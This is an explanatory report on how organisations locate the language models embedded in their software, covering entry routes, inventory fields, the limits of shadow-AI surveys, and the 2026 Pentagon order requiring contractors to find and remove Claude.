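# How organisations find the language models inside their software

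## Where language models sit in software, and what an inventory records

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people know such models through chatbots like ChatGPT. Organisations also build language models into other software, where they may sort incoming email, summarise files or pull dates and amounts out of scanned forms. The people who use this software may never learn that it contains a language model.

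An inventory is a maintained list of the language models in an organisation's software, or of the purposes for which the organisation uses AI. Organisations need one because they can't test, replace or switch off a model, or answer a regulator's question about it, without knowing where it runs. The list is hard to compile because models enter software by several routes, most of which bypass the records that companies already keep of their software.

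Weber (2024), in *Large Language Models as Software Components*, distinguished an embedded model from a chatbot by who writes the prompt, the text that goes into the model. With an embedded model, the software writes the prompt and processes the output. A person who asks a chatbot to summarise a letter writes the prompt and handles the reply themselves. In an office system, program code adds fixed instructions to the letter, sends both to the model, checks the format of the reply and stores it in a database. Weber called the piece of software that does this for one task an "LLM component" (LLM stands for large language model). The similar term "model component" means a language model, or a call to one, that does one job inside a larger software system.

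The words "one job" matter for counting. Weber took apart 11 applications and found 21 components in them. Excel Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for spreadsheets, accounted for four: one to detect what the user wants, one to carry out actions, one to advise and one to explain. The sample leans towards industrial and technical applications, most of them with published designs, so it gives no average for business software in general. (Weber also looked at commercially advertised products and found that their makers typically kept the inner workings to themselves.)

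Many official lists instead count use cases, each of which is one purpose for which an organisation uses AI. A use case may involve several model components, and one component may serve several use cases. "Help with spreadsheets", for example, is one use case but four components by Weber's count. Two careful people can therefore list the same software and get very different totals.

### Six ways a model enters a system

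The example used here is a fictional insurer whose claims-handling system contains six model components, each of which arrived by a different route. The other companies and products named below are real.

The insurer's own developers wrote the **email classifier**. Their code sends each incoming message over the internet to a provider, a company that develops models and offers them to others, and gets back a label such as "new claim" or "complaint". The request goes through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The model stays on the provider's computers.

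The **local search model** helps adjusters, the employees who assess claims, find similar old cases. It is pre-trained, which means that someone else had already trained it when the insurer's developers downloaded its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The developers put the weights in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The container is now on the insurer's own servers.

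The insurer rents its case-management suite from a vendor. The vendor runs the suite in its own cloud, and one day it switched on a **summariser** for claim files. Guidewire, a real company that sells software to insurers, has added a similar feature. *Guidewire Announces Las Leñas Release and AI Innovations to Transform P&C Insurance* (Insurtech Insights) describes a tool that processes documents and summarises claim notes. Insurers can also choose a different model for each task under a framework that Guidewire (2026) launched in August.

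A vendor can also add a new model supplier to a product that the customer already has. In January 2026, Microsoft began enabling models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by default for most commercial customers of its Copilot products. It left them off by default in the European Union, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. Where the models were on by default, customers gained a second model supplier unless an administrator opted out.

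The fourth component is a **document reader**, to which the suite sends scanned medical reports and repair bills. It is made by another firm, with which the insurer has no contract, and that firm has added a language model to it. For the insurer, the model is an indirect dependency: a part that enters a system through another part or supplier rather than by the owner's choice. Real chains of this kind can be hard to trace to the end. When Verisk (2024) announced automatic summaries in Discovery Navigator, a tool that claims staff use to review medical records, it disclosed that the feature used Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives access to models from several companies. The announcement did not name the model, so an insurer could not have learned from it whose model summarised the records.

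An analyst at the invented insurer wrote the **nightly script**. It sends the day's claim notes to a provider's API, using an account the analyst pays for, and writes a list of suspicious claims to a shared spreadsheet. Investigators open the spreadsheet every morning without knowing how the list is produced. This is shadow AI, meaning AI used in an organisation without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for its systems. The term also covers an employee pasting text into a chatbot, but the script is fully a model component because a program writes the prompt and other people's work depends on the output.

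Finally, the **letter-drafting function** sends its requests to a model gateway, a service between an application and model providers that decides which model answers a request. Large companies build such gateways to avoid managing dozens of separate connections. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) described PayPal's gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business use cases with more than 100 models. A program sends a request with the name of a model. The gateway checks whether the caller may use that model, uses a registry to find where the model runs, translates the request into the chosen vendor's format and forwards it. Administrators can change the vendor or region behind a model without changing the program.

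Some gateways give the program even less control over which model it uses. For each prompt, Microsoft's *Model Router* picks one of 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. With such a router, two letters the insurer drafts in the same minute can come from different companies' models.

### What a list of installed software misses

Companies have long kept lists of the programs on their computers. Many now also collect a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a piece of software's parts and how they depend on each other. Standards bodies have since extended the format to AI models and cloud services (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*). A conventional list of installed software would serve the invented insurer badly.

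| Component | What the list contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Email classifier | At most a code library for reaching the provider | The model, which runs on the provider's computers |
| Local search model | The container and its code libraries | The weights, which sit in the container as a data file |
| Summariser | The suite, if the list covers rented software | The feature and the model behind it |
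| Document reader | Nothing | The reader, its maker and the model |
| Nightly script | The programming language on the analyst's computer | The script and the model it calls |
| Letter drafting | At most a code library for reaching the gateway | The model that the gateway picks for each letter |

Five of the six call their model over a network, which installs nothing. Merritt Baer, chief security officer of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that when employees first signed up for online software without permission, each new application brought a new login and a new entry in the logs. AI dependencies, Baer said, are instead "embedded inside other vendors' features, invoked dynamically rather than persistently installed".

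An inventory can miss the local search model even though it is on the insurer's own servers. Developers normally declare the code libraries they use in a file that an installation tool reads. They don't have to declare a pre-trained model this way, because one line of code containing the model's name can download and load it. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models. In 236 of them (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. Only 85 projects (21.2%) named all their models in a configuration file or in the documentation, and 47 (12%) specified a version.

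Projects with several models were the worst documented. Of these 208 projects, 28 listed every model outside the code, compared with 57 of the 193 projects with a single model. The data come from February 2024 and include models for images and sound, so the proportions may not fit a company that works with language models under stricter rules today. But the poor documentation has a general cause, which is that software runs equally well whether or not anyone records the models it uses.

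Even a correct entry can go out of date while the model name in it stays the same. A model name refers to a combination of weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware, and the provider can change any of these on its own schedule. To test how stable this combination is, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Four of the names included a date, which was meant to indicate a fixed version. OpenAI returned each reply with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that served the request. Across 69,600 replies, every name returned more than one fingerprint. A version from May 2024 had the fewest, with 37, while the undated name gpt-4.1 had 223.

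That finding should be read cautiously because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a move to different hardware could alter it without changing the weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured the models' output instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next pieces of text. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something affecting the output has changed.

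Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints of seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Both studies tested one OpenAI version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints for it the following spring. The periods differ, and Chauvin and colleagues set their threshold too high to detect small shifts. Still, most fingerprint changes most likely come from the systems around a model and barely affect its answers. Real changes under a fixed name do happen, more at some providers than at others. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which outside companies often host.

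A gateway adds another source of change. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the available providers, and the conditions under which a gateway falls back on another one, change more often than deployed code. A reviewer could read every line of the insurer's letter-drafting function and find only the gateway's address.

The opposite problem arises when one model does several jobs. If the email classifier and the nightly script call the same model from the same provider, a list of models would have one row for both, although a misfiled complaint and a false suspicion of fraud are very different errors. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects from release to release and recorded an addition whenever a project called a model from a new place in the code, even if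 it already used that model elsewhere. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 steps between releases, about one in seven, and projects tended to add models instead of replacing them. A list organised by model name would miss part of that growth.

### Four kinds of evidence

An entry in an inventory can rest on what people declare, what suppliers document, what code contains or what running systems do.

Declarations are easy to collect, usually through a questionnaire, and they can cover purpose and ownership, which machine records don't reliably show. They include only what people know about and are willing to report. The insurer's developers would report the classifier, the search model and the letter drafting. Adjusters might mention the summariser because they click on it. The analyst has a reason to keep quiet, and nobody on the staff knows about the model in the document reader.

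For that reader, the most promising sources are suppliers' contracts, release notes, and lists of the other companies that process a customer's data on the supplier's behalf. Baer advised companies to make their vendors disclose which models they rely on, where those models run and what takes over if one fails, and to ask before a crisis, while the customer still has leverage. The insurer would have to ask the vendor of the suite, who would have to pass the question on, and each company asked can answer late or vaguely.

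Code is more direct evidence. A search of the insurer's own programs would find the provider's address in the email classifier and the name of the downloaded model in the search function. It would miss the summariser and the document reader, because the insurer does not hold their code, and it would miss the nightly script as long as the analyst keeps it on a private drive. Code also shows only what a program could do, so the search may find an old function that calls a model but has not run for a year.

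Records of running systems settle that point. Baer recommended logging which services call models, at which endpoints and with what class of data, either at the gateway or elsewhere on the requests' path. Such a log would show the nightly script if the analyst's computer uses the company network. PayPal's gateway is designed to produce a usage record for each request, tied to a user or a registered application, but a request that goes straight to a provider leaves no record there. Each usage record identifies the application but not necessarily the job, so three components inside one application can look like one unless the caller adds a label. None of these records would cover the summariser or the document reader, whose requests start from the vendors' own servers and never cross the insurer's network.

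A log can also name the wrong model. Microsoft puts the name of the chosen model into every response from its router and advises customers to record it, and InfoQ (2026) noted that this makes the router's choices auditable afterwards. But the customer relies on the operator to report the name truthfully. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways by sending them questions in mathematics, science, recent events and geography and comparing the answers with profiles of known models. They found cases in which a customer asked for one model and got another without being told. A model name in a response is therefore best treated as a supplier's statement, even though it comes from a running system.

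### Recall and false positives

Recall and false positives describe how well a search for model components works. Recall is the share of the software's model components that the search finds. False positives are items it wrongly reports as model components.

Suppose the insurer finds five items by sending out a questionnaire and searching its own code. Four are real: the email classifier, the local search model, the summariser and the letter-drafting function. The fifth is an address checker that a manager described as "AI" but that follows fixed rules. The insurer has found four of its six components, a recall of 67%, with one false positive. If it then finds the nightly script by monitoring its network, recall rises to five out of six, or 83%. The document reader, which handles medical reports, is still missing, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to the remaining risk.

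A search can score well on either precision or recall while doing badly on the other. For example, a search that reported every program in the company would have perfect recall, but it would be useless because it wouldn't show which programs contain language models.

False positives are easier to measure than missed components, because someone can check the items that a search reports. Banyongrakkul and colleagues inspected 383 files that a text search had flagged as using a pre-trained model, and 73 of them (19%) were false positives. Some contained the matching words only in a comment, others used a similarly named function from an unrelated library, and the rest were demonstration files or copies of other people's code. Checking these results gives no information about the files that the search missed. Calculating recall requires the true total, which is what an organisation is searching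 to find out. We know that the insurer has exactly six components only because the example is invented. A real company can at best test its search on a small part of its systems that people have already gone through by hand, and the result may not hold for the rest.

### The fields of an entry

A useful entry describes one component doing one job. Here are two from the invented insurer, one well documented and one not.

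| Field | Email classifier | Document reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The dated version that the code requests, with the day of the last check | Unknown |
| Provider | The company whose API the code calls | Unknown; the reader's maker is known from the suite vendor |
| Task | Assigns one label to each incoming email | Extracts dates, diagnoses and amounts from scans |
| Data seen | Customers' emails, including attachments | Medical reports and repair bills |
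| Actions allowed | Moves an email to a work queue | Fills in fields in the claim file |
| Owner | The head of the mailroom software team | The manager of the contract for the suite |
| How verified | Code and network log | Supplier's statement only |

The model field needs a date because a version name records what the customer requested, and the provider can change what it serves under that name, as the fingerprints and shifting probabilities show. For the letter-drafting function, no single name would be correct, so the entry has to list all the models that the gateway may choose from. The insurer can control that list if its gateway allows it. Microsoft's router, for instance, lets a customer restrict the choice to approved models, which excludes new models until the customer adds them.

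"Data seen" and "actions allowed" determine how much harm an error or a leak could do, and they can change while the model stays the same. If the insurer let the document reader's output trigger small payments automatically, the model would be as accurate as before, but a misread amount would cost money before anyone had looked at it. The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the component off. Switching off a component in purchased software may mean ending a contract or giving up a feature that a whole department depends on.

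Readers can use the last field to judge how far to trust the others. Writing "unknown" in the entry for the document reader gives the contract manager a definite question to put to the vendor, whereas a blank cell could equally mean that nobody had looked.

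## Surveys of shadow AI and what they measure

Most published figures on shadow AI come from surveys of employees or managers about AI use at work. The newest covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. *Policy without control*, Emerging Europe's analysis of the results, reports that security incidents involving shadow AI reached 43%, up from 20% a year earlier. Another widely quoted figure comes from a University of Melbourne survey, in which 44% of AI users admitted using AI against their employer's rules. The two percentages measure different groups, breached organisations and individual AI users, and neither counts the language models in software.

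### Incidents at breached organisations

The 43% comes from IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM pays for the study, analyses the answers and publishes the results. IBM also sells security products of the kinds the findings favour, as Emerging Europe pointed out. When IBM (2026) announced the latest edition, it led with attacks that use AI and did not mention shadow AI.

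For the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 breached organisations with executives, security staff and other managers who knew about the breach. It asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Of the organisations, 20% answered yes, 69% answered no and 11% were unsure.

An organisation can answer yes only if someone used AI without approval, an incident followed, and investigators connected the two. A no can mean that the organisation had no shadow AI, that its shadow AI did no harm, or that nobody noticed. IBM acknowledged that organisations often don't look for shadow AI. Only 37% of the sample had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, and 34% of that group regularly audited for unapproved AI. About one organisation in eight was therefore known to run regular audits, so most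 of the noes came from organisations that may never have checked.

The best-known cost figure has the same weakness. IBM reported that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with low levels or none. An organisation that has never searched for shadow AI is likely to report a low level, so the two groups may differ in how hard they looked as well as in how much they had.

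In the 2026 edition, the share of organisations with a finished AI policy fell to 32%. Another 33% were still writing one, up from 22%, and 35% had none. Emerging Europe also reported that 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI. If IBM again asked only organisations with a policy about audits, about 9% of the full sample is known to audit regularly.

### A rate among breached organisations

IBM's percentages are easy to misread because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach. IBM (2025) itself wrote in its press release for the 2025 edition that "one in five organizations reported a breach due to shadow AI", without specifying that the sample included only breached organisations. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this qualification in its introduction but omits it in the next section.

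Suppose a country has 10,000 companies and 1,000 of them suffer a data breach in a given year. If 20% of the breached companies report that shadow AI was involved, that is 200 companies, or 2% of all companies in the country. Applying the 20% to all 10,000 would give 2,000, which is ten times too many. The size of the error depends on how common breaches are, which can't be estimated from IBM's study because it included only companies that had a breach.

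The 2% also doesn't measure how many companies have shadow AI. Ponemon would not have interviewed the other 9,000 companies, and nearly all of them could be using unapproved AI that hasn't caused a breach. The misreading therefore exaggerates how many companies have had a breach involving shadow AI and probably understates how many have shadow AI.

Summaries of the 2026 edition contain similar confusions. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the 43% as a share of security incidents, although the 2025 question was about organisations. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, described the 68% without finished AI policies as a share of organisations that had suffered an AI-related incident. Emerging Europe described it as a share of all breached organisations, which is more likely to be right because IBM calculated the equivalent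 figure for 2025 from the whole sample.

Even for breached organisations, the percentages are rough. IBM chose its 2025 sample by judgement, left out very small and very large breaches, and did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It believed the sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and it warned readers not to attach margins of error to the results.

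### Employees who break the rules

Surveys of employees come closer to measuring everyday use. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Only the people with jobs, more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, were asked about work. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently.

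The question began "At your work, how often have you…" and then listed behaviours. One was using AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines. Of the employees who used AI, 13% said they had done this rarely and 31% sometimes or more often, which together make the 44%. Another was avoiding revealing the use of AI tools, which 19% said they had done rarely and 42% sometimes or more often, a total of 61%.

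Both percentages leave out people who don't use AI at work. Since 27% of employees said they never use it intentionally, the 44% corresponds to about 32% of all employees, and the 61% to about 45%. Canale and Soulis cited both numbers as shares of employees in general.

Breaking a rule about AI is also different from using an unapproved tool. An employee who pastes customer data into a chatbot that the company pays for may be breaking the rules with an approved tool. Another may use a free chatbot at a company that has no rules on AI. Only about two in five employees told Gillespie and colleagues that their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Among AI users, 70% used free public tools for work and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. Free tools are not necessarily forbidden, and 56% of AI users had used AI tools without knowing whether this was allowed.

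Breaches of policy, including uploads of sensitive data to public tools, were most common where employers had banned generative AI. There, 67% of AI users reported such behaviour, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that bans may be ineffective. The comparison doesn't show whether they are, because employers may have imposed bans in response to misuse, and the same behaviour is more likely to count as a breach under stricter rules.

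The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warned that employees may still have understated their misuse to make a better impression.

### Figures from sellers

Companies that sell AI or security software publish their own numbers. Canale and Soulis cited a 2024 study of 31,000 people in which Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Microsoft sells employers AI tools for their staff, so it benefits if employers find that number alarming.

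Other sellers make claims about "visibility", meaning how much of its AI an organisation can see. Canale and Soulis quoted one vendor as reporting that security programmes detect "roughly a third" of their organisation's AI, which amounts to claiming that existing searches have a recall of about 33%. But if a vendor treats its own product's findings as the true total, the figure only compares that product with the customer's other tools and omits any AI that both missed. Such a figure is best read as advertising unless the vendor explains how it established the total.

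The same vendor also reported that, across nearly 10,000 developer environments, 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program through which an AI system can use tools or data. A count of installed programs doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, though developers are far from typical employees.

### Unapproved use and unlisted components

Public discussion of these surveys often mixes up three quantities: how many employees use unapproved tools, how many organisations lack an inventory, and how many model components are inside approved software. The table applies each to the invented insurer.

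| Quantity | Closest survey question | What the answer would reveal at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use unapproved tools | Gillespie and colleagues: how often employees use AI against the rules | The analyst's nightly script, if the analyst answers honestly |
| Organisations without an inventory | IBM: whether the organisation has policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI | Whether a policy exists |
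| Unlisted components in approved software | IBM: where the AI came from, asked after an AI-related incident | Nothing until something goes wrong |

The employee survey excludes most model components because Gillespie and colleagues asked only about intentional use. They told respondents that this differs from passive use, in which AI works behind the scenes in tools such as email filters and search engines. The distinction was reasonable in a study of how people behave. But an adjuster at the insurer, working with claim files that contain dates and amounts from the document reader, would correctly answer "never" when asked how often they intentionally use AI.

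Suppose the analyst deletes the nightly script and every employee starts to follow the rules. A survey would then find no shadow AI at the insurer, but the insurer would still have five model components. Its developers built three with permission, and the other two came with the case-management suite, which managers had approved. If nobody has compiled an inventory, all five are unlisted.

Conversely, if a hundred adjusters secretly pasted letters into a public chatbot, the insurer would have a serious problem with confidential data and a very poor survey result. But its software would contain no additional model component, because no program would be writing the prompts.

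Questions to managers don't fill the gap. A company can write an AI policy without knowing where its models run. IBM asked organisations with policies about six measures, including approval processes, staff training and audits for unapproved AI, but an inventory was not among them. Auditors looking for unapproved AI might find the nightly script but would have no reason to report a summariser inside a suite that the company had approved.

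Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how much their organisation uses AI, and 23% answered "not at all". Some of them were no doubt right, but others may use software whose makers have added a model without drawing attention to it. The survey cannot distinguish between the two groups.

IBM came closest to measuring AI in purchased software when it asked about incidents involving an organisation's AI models or applications. In the 2025 edition, 13% of the 600 organisations, or about 78, had suffered a breach through such an incident. Of these, 29% said the AI came from a vendor's online service and 19% from a vendor's product running on their own premises, so nearly half of the incidents involved AI that someone else had supplied. The group is small and includes only organisations that knew AI was involved.

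### What surveys can still show

Despite these limits, surveys are hard to replace as evidence of covert use, which leaves few other traces. If an employee photographs a document with a private phone and gives it to a chatbot, there is no record on the company's network, and a detector installed on company laptops, such as the one Canale and Soulis built, wouldn't detect it either. The employee might admit it in an anonymous survey run by a university, but is less likely to do so in a questionnaire from the employer. Managers' impressions are a poor substitute for surveys. Canale and Soulis cited a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, the older practice of using any technology without the IT department's approval, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent.

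Repeated surveys can also show a trend even when each result is too low, as long as the questions stay the same and employees hide about the same share of their AI use each time. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The share who said their organisation used AI rose much faster, from 34% to 71%. But the 2022 survey offered the answers yes, no and don't know, while the 2024 survey used a scale on which even "to a small extent" counted as use. The new scale may account for part of that increase.

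IBM's rise from 20% to 43% is harder to explain away. Even if every organisation that was unsure in 2025 had had a shadow AI incident, the earlier figure would have been only 31%. In two random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five percentage points. IBM's samples were not random and contained different organisations each year, but Ponemon matched them by industry, size and region, among other things. More thorough searching probably doesn't explain the rise either, since the reported share of organisations that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. Some of the increase could be due to managers becoming more familiar with the term "shadow AI" and applying it to incidents they would previously have described differently, but incidents involving unapproved AI probably became more common among the kinds of organisations IBM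 studies.

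## The Pentagon's order to find and remove Claude

Employees face no penalty for hiding AI use from a survey, nor do managers for answering "unsure". In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its units and contractors a much stronger reason to look. It ordered them to find Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and remove it from military work by a fixed date. This became one of the largest known searches for a single company's models, and it is a useful test of how well organisations can find model components when they have to.

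### The dispute and the designation

Claude was the first AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic was willing to let the military use it for anything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Fortune (2026) quoted the Pentagon as saying that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The company also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals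 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

Hegseth relied on two laws, which later affected how contractors could read the forms they had to fill in. One, known as section 3252, covers purchases for national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, works through contract clauses that restrict the use of a designated product to perform a contract, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider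 ban on doing business with Anthropic, effective 2 April. The designation under the Supply Chain Security Act stayed in force.

### How the order reached contractors

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave senior military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that officials were to start with the systems that supported the most critical missions. They could do so only if they already knew which of their systems contained Claude.

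The ban also applied to contractors' work for the department. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify the contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days.

That period would have ended on 2 September, but on 2 April Davies signed a second memo that restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports that the two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies signed the second memo on the day Judge Lin's order took effect, which may explain the omission, but the Pentagon did not respond to Breaking Defense's questions.

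Some contractors passed the order on quickly and in very general terms. General Atomics, which makes military drones, sent suppliers a one-page notice in April, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), that still contained the phrase Davies had dropped. The company told them that the restriction applied to all defence contracts and instructed them to read the memo, review their orders from General Atomics and "take appropriate measures, as needed". It did not explain in the notice what counted as use of Claude or where suppliers should look for it.

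The official route was slower. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, wrote to its contractors asking them to find all use of Anthropic in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. The laboratory wanted four extra weeks for paperwork and contract changes before the Pentagon's deadline.

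By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, but those that first heard of the order through this letter had 23 days to search their systems and those of their suppliers. The contractors sent their reports through an online form hosted by Microsoft.

The scope of the search had meanwhile changed more than once. Hegseth's announcement in February covered all business with Anthropic, including a contractor's work for civilian customers. The government later limited the ban to defence contracts, but the laboratory's letter again referred to use anywhere in a contractor's systems. Which systems a company needed to include in its inventory therefore depended on which document it had read.

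### What contractors had to certify

By mid-July, Mayer Brown's lawyers were seeing a different form from almost every office. Some agencies only asked a contractor to tick whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in performing a particular contract. The lawyers saw one such form worded so confusingly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

The longest questionnaires tended to come from prime contractors, the companies that hold a contract with the government and hire others for parts of the work. They asked a subcontractor about four things:

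- its own use of Anthropic's products, APIs or models
- anything it delivered that ran on Anthropic's technology or had the technology built in
- use of Anthropic by its own subcontractors and by vendors further down the chain, in delivering the subcontractor's product
- any plans to adopt Anthropic's products in future.

If the subcontractor found anything, it also had to state whether it could remove it completely, and by when.

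The question about vendors further down the chain covers indirect dependencies, which are the hardest entries in any inventory to fill in. An inventory cannot answer the question about future plans, because it lists only the model components in existing software, and a plan to buy a product next year may be known only to a manager.

Many questionnaires ended with a certification under the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly give the federal government false information. A contractor took a legal risk if it signed without searching, or if it searched carefully but claimed more than the search could support. Mayer Brown advised clients not to certify more than they had verified.

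Some prime contractors made this advice difficult to follow by writing certifications with two options. The subcontractor could certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its vendors, or it could report the use it had found and attach a plan to remove it by a fixed date. Neither option let a company say that it had found nothing in its own code but was still waiting for answers from some suppliers. In such cases, Mayer Brown recommended a tailored reply stating which systems and contracts the company had reviewed and what it had assumed about the rest.

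### Using Claude, embedding it and shipping code it wrote

Much of the confusion came from treating three uses of Claude as one. A person can use Claude as a tool, for example by asking it to check a document. A developer can embed Claude in a program, so that the program sends Claude a request whenever it runs. Claude can also write code for a program that never calls a model. Claude is a model component only in the second case, but all three involve an Anthropic product.

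The table shows how the answers to two typical questions come apart.

| What the contractor did | Does the delivered software contain Claude? | Did the contractor use Claude in performing the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked Claude to review the program's code | No | Yes |
| The program sends reports to Claude to be summarised | Yes | Yes |
| Claude wrote part of the code, and the finished program calls no model | No | Yes, while the work was going on |
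| The accounts department used Claude to prepare the contract's invoices | No | Only if supporting work counts |

Suppose two companies each deliver a scheduling program to the Air Force. Developers at both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but neither program contains a model. The first company's customer asks whether any deliverable integrates Anthropic technology, and the company truthfully answers no. The second company's customer asks whether the company uses Anthropic products in performing the contract, and it truthfully answers yes. Neither program carries any risk of a model failing during an operation, but only the second company's program is listed as affected by the ban.

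The two companies could also disagree about whether to report code that Claude wrote. In March, government lawyers told Judge Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Wiley Connect noted that the lawyers left the Pentagon free to forbid this by other means. A contractor that relied on the lawyers' statement could leave the code out of its report. But Judge Lin had blocked that designation by the time the July letters went out, and the clauses under the other law restrict use in performing a contract, so a contractor that read them closely might decide to report the same code.

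Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* described an industry representative whose member companies used Anthropic's models to test, check or review code but did not put them in their products. Early on, the members most often asked whether anyone had seen official guidance, and the answer was no. Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, had built its products on Claude. It moved the customer versions to Google's Gemini and kept using Claude for its own programming. Harold Schultz Neto, its head of product, was more worried about losing Claude as a programming tool than about replacing it in the products.

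Other companies were more cautious. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures told CNBC that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, because they read the requirements very strictly. Dropping Claude everywhere makes the form easier to answer because the company no longer has to decide which uses count, but it still has to answer the question about suppliers.

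In an inventory of language models, a report of code written by Claude is a false positive, because the software contains no model. Such a report is also very hard to check, because a search of the finished program would find no provider's address or model name. Any evidence would be in the developers' accounts, bills and work histories.

### Why a company may not know the answer

A contractor that has settled all these definitions may still be unable to fill in the form, because Claude also reaches customers through other companies. The Jerusalem Post reported that Microsoft continued to offer Claude to customers other than the Department of War through its office software, its programming platform GitHub and its AI Foundry service. Those customers include defence contractors, so a contractor could legitimately have had Claude in the office software its staff used to write reports for the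 Air Force.

Microsoft began switching Claude on by default for most commercial Copilot customers in January, so an employee using Copilot in July could get an answer from Claude without an account or contract with Anthropic.

UAB, a public university in Alabama, had to write rules for this situation. It barred its staff from using standalone Claude with university data or on university devices, but let them continue to use the Claude models inside Microsoft Copilot, except on projects funded by Department of War grants. A researcher with one military grant and one civilian grant may therefore use Claude in Copilot on the civilian project but not the military one. To follow the rule, the researcher has to know which model Copilot is using, and an auditor would need a record that links each request to a grant.

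Suppose the invented insurer also processed medical claims for the military and received one of the long questionnaires. It could answer the questions about the email classifier by reading the code. It could rule out Claude as the local search model, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights for download. It would have to check whether the gateway can send letter-drafting requests to Claude and whether it ever has.

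The other three would be harder. The insurer would depend on its suppliers' answers for the summariser and the document reader. It would learn of the nightly script only if the analyst came forward or someone checked the network logs. After 23 days the insurer might have solid evidence for three of its six components, but it would have to sign for all six.

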